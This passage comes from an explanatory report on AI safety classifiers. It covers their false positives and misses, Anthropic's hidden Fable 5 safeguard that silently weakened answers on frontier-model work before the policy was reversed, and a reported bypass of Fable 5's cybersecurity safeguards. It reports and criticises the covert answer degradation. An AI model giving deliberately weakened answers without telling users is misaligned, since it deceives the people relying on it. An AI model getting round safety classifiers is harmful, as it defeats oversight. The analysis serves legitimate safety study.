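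They relabelled the images with a Microsoft image classifier, after checking a sample of 1,024 by hand to choose its threshold. On one test set, better training settings had already lowered the false positive rate from 22.3% to 16.9%. Cleaner labels lowered it to 9.6%, while the share of sexual images that the classifier caught stayed between 87% and 89%. The repair required some labelling work and retraining the classifier, but no model had to be rebuilt.

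DALL·E 3 also regenerates images that its output classifier flags. The system resubmits the prompt and uses the classifier to steer the new image away from sexual content. As with regenerated text, users can't see the false positives.

### A safeguard that users could not see

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a visible fallback for biology and cybersecurity requests, but it deliberately hid the safeguard for requests to help develop frontier language models, such as designing training infrastructure or AI chips. If the system detected such a request, Fable 5 gave a weaker answer without notifying the user.

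Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the original system card's description of a safeguard that weakened the model's answers. Its methods included altering the prompt and steering the model's internal activity. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, roughly 30% of their requests would have received weaker answers. AI developers probably send more than average, so the share would be lower, but still far above 0.03%.

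People learned about the safeguard from the company's documentation, not from a bad answer. It was described on page 13 of a 319-page system card, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, and protests began within hours of the release.

Goldman (2026) collected the objections in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, called it appalling to lose access to a research tool in secret. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else.

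Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable 5 could speed up developers with weaker safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, but it expected the developers it worried about most to ignore that ban.

Within two days, Anthropic apologised and changed the policy. Flagged requests in its apps now go visibly to Opus 4.8, and API developers receive a reason for the refusal. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while an invisible one could be narrower, with "very few false positives". It called choosing the invisible safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might now see more false positives.

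### Whether hiding a safeguard reduces the harm

The first part of Anthropic's argument is sound. Suppose the example detector from the theory section uses its prompt threshold of 2.27, with 1.2% false positives and 23% misses. If attackers learn from visible flags how to lower their scores by one point, the operator has to lower the threshold by one point to keep the same miss rate. False positives then rise nearly ninefold, to about 10%.

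Hiding the flags is still worse if each hidden false positive does more than nine times as much harm as a visible one. A user who sees a fallback loses only the difference in quality between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, and can rephrase the question or try another company's model. A researcher who unknowingly receives a weakened answer might spend days testing a bad design. thezvi adds that people whose requests never triggered the safeguard would start to suspect every odd answer about machine learning, and so would rather have ten times as many visible interventions.

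Such suspicion would be hard to dispel because the category has no clear boundary. The LessWrong post *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that frontier development blends into other AI research, including safety work. After the reversal, a reader who commented on the post described being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The answers were good enough that the reader wouldn't have known without the notice. This is one person's experience, but it shows how a user can miss even a complete change of model.

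Users also can't help correct hidden errors. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* noted that examples of the visible biology and cybersecurity filters misfiring were soon spreading online. Within two months of launch, Anthropic had released the classifier that cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. If the example's visible filter improved that much without missing more harm, its false positive rate would fall from 10% to about 1.5%, close to the hidden filter's 1.2%. This comparison overstates the benefit of visibility, because complaints don't account for all of the biology improvement.

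An operator can look for hidden errors itself. Anthropic says it found during development that early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in the model. Staff can also review a sample of flagged requests, though they often won't know what the user was trying to do.

Secrecy also gives less protection against a determined rival than against an ordinary user, because a company that trains language models can run the same tasks on several models and compare the results, while a student with one question can't. The hidden safeguard might have let Anthropic make fewer mistakes at first, but it left the job of finding them to the people least able to do it.

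### A bypass that took the model offline

The other case from that month was a miss. Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and on 12 June the US government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

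Anthropic considered the bypass minor. With it, Fable 5 had identified some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code demonstrating how to exploit one. In Anthropic's tests, less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could produce the demonstration. By this account, the bypass only let through probably harmless requests that were blocked as a safety margin.

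The classifier had still failed to block something Anthropic wanted blocked, so this was a miss under the company's policy even if it did little harm. Most of the public evidence about how severe it was comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the answer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* relies on the company's announcement for the same points.

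Anthropic trained a new classifier in about two weeks. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. That percentage applies only to the known technique, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle a new one.

The suspension was probably the greater harm. For 19 days, every session that would have used Fable 5 had to use another model or wait. If use was steady, this affected as many sessions as a fallback rate five percentage points higher would over 380 days. An operator that expects such a response to any publicised bypass has a strong reason to accept many more false positives, even when the bypass does little damage. Its threshold then depends on the government's reaction as well as the harm from misuse.

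Anthropic's later policy somewhat supports its view of the bypass. Two months after the suspension, Anthropic let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, which allowed much of the kind of work that the bypass had unlocked. But this policy was also Anthropic's own judgment, and other models had improved in the meantime.

Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft rates a bypass by how much capability an attacker gains, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A shared scale could help a government tell a minor miss from a dangerous one before acting. Anthropic also opened a programme for researchers to submit new bypasses, which should reveal more misses.

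### Errors that nobody reports

These cases can't show which placement fails most often. A live filter has millions of users who might complain, while only a handful of people may ever read what a pretraining filter removed. Live filters could therefore draw more reports even if they don't make more errors. Journalists are also more likely to cover a dispute with a government than a thousand students who each had one answer blocked. The protests over the hidden safeguard were about the policy and weren't prompted by a confirmed false positive.

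An operator can estimate how many false positives go unreported by comparing complaints with a random sample of blocked requests. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 blocked requests and judge 300 harmless, but only six of those 300 drew a complaint. About 2% of wrongful blocks lead to a complaint, so each complaint represents roughly 50 errors. This calculation is impossible for a hidden safeguard, because users don't know when to complain.

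Misses are much harder to sample. With the example prompt filter and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, only about 1 in 42,000 requests that pass is harmful. Among pages that pass the example pretraining filter, about 1 in 2,800 is harmful. A reviewer could read thousands of texts that passed either filter and find nothing wrong. Operators can submit known harmful texts to see how many get through, but this measures only the kinds of misses they have already thought of.
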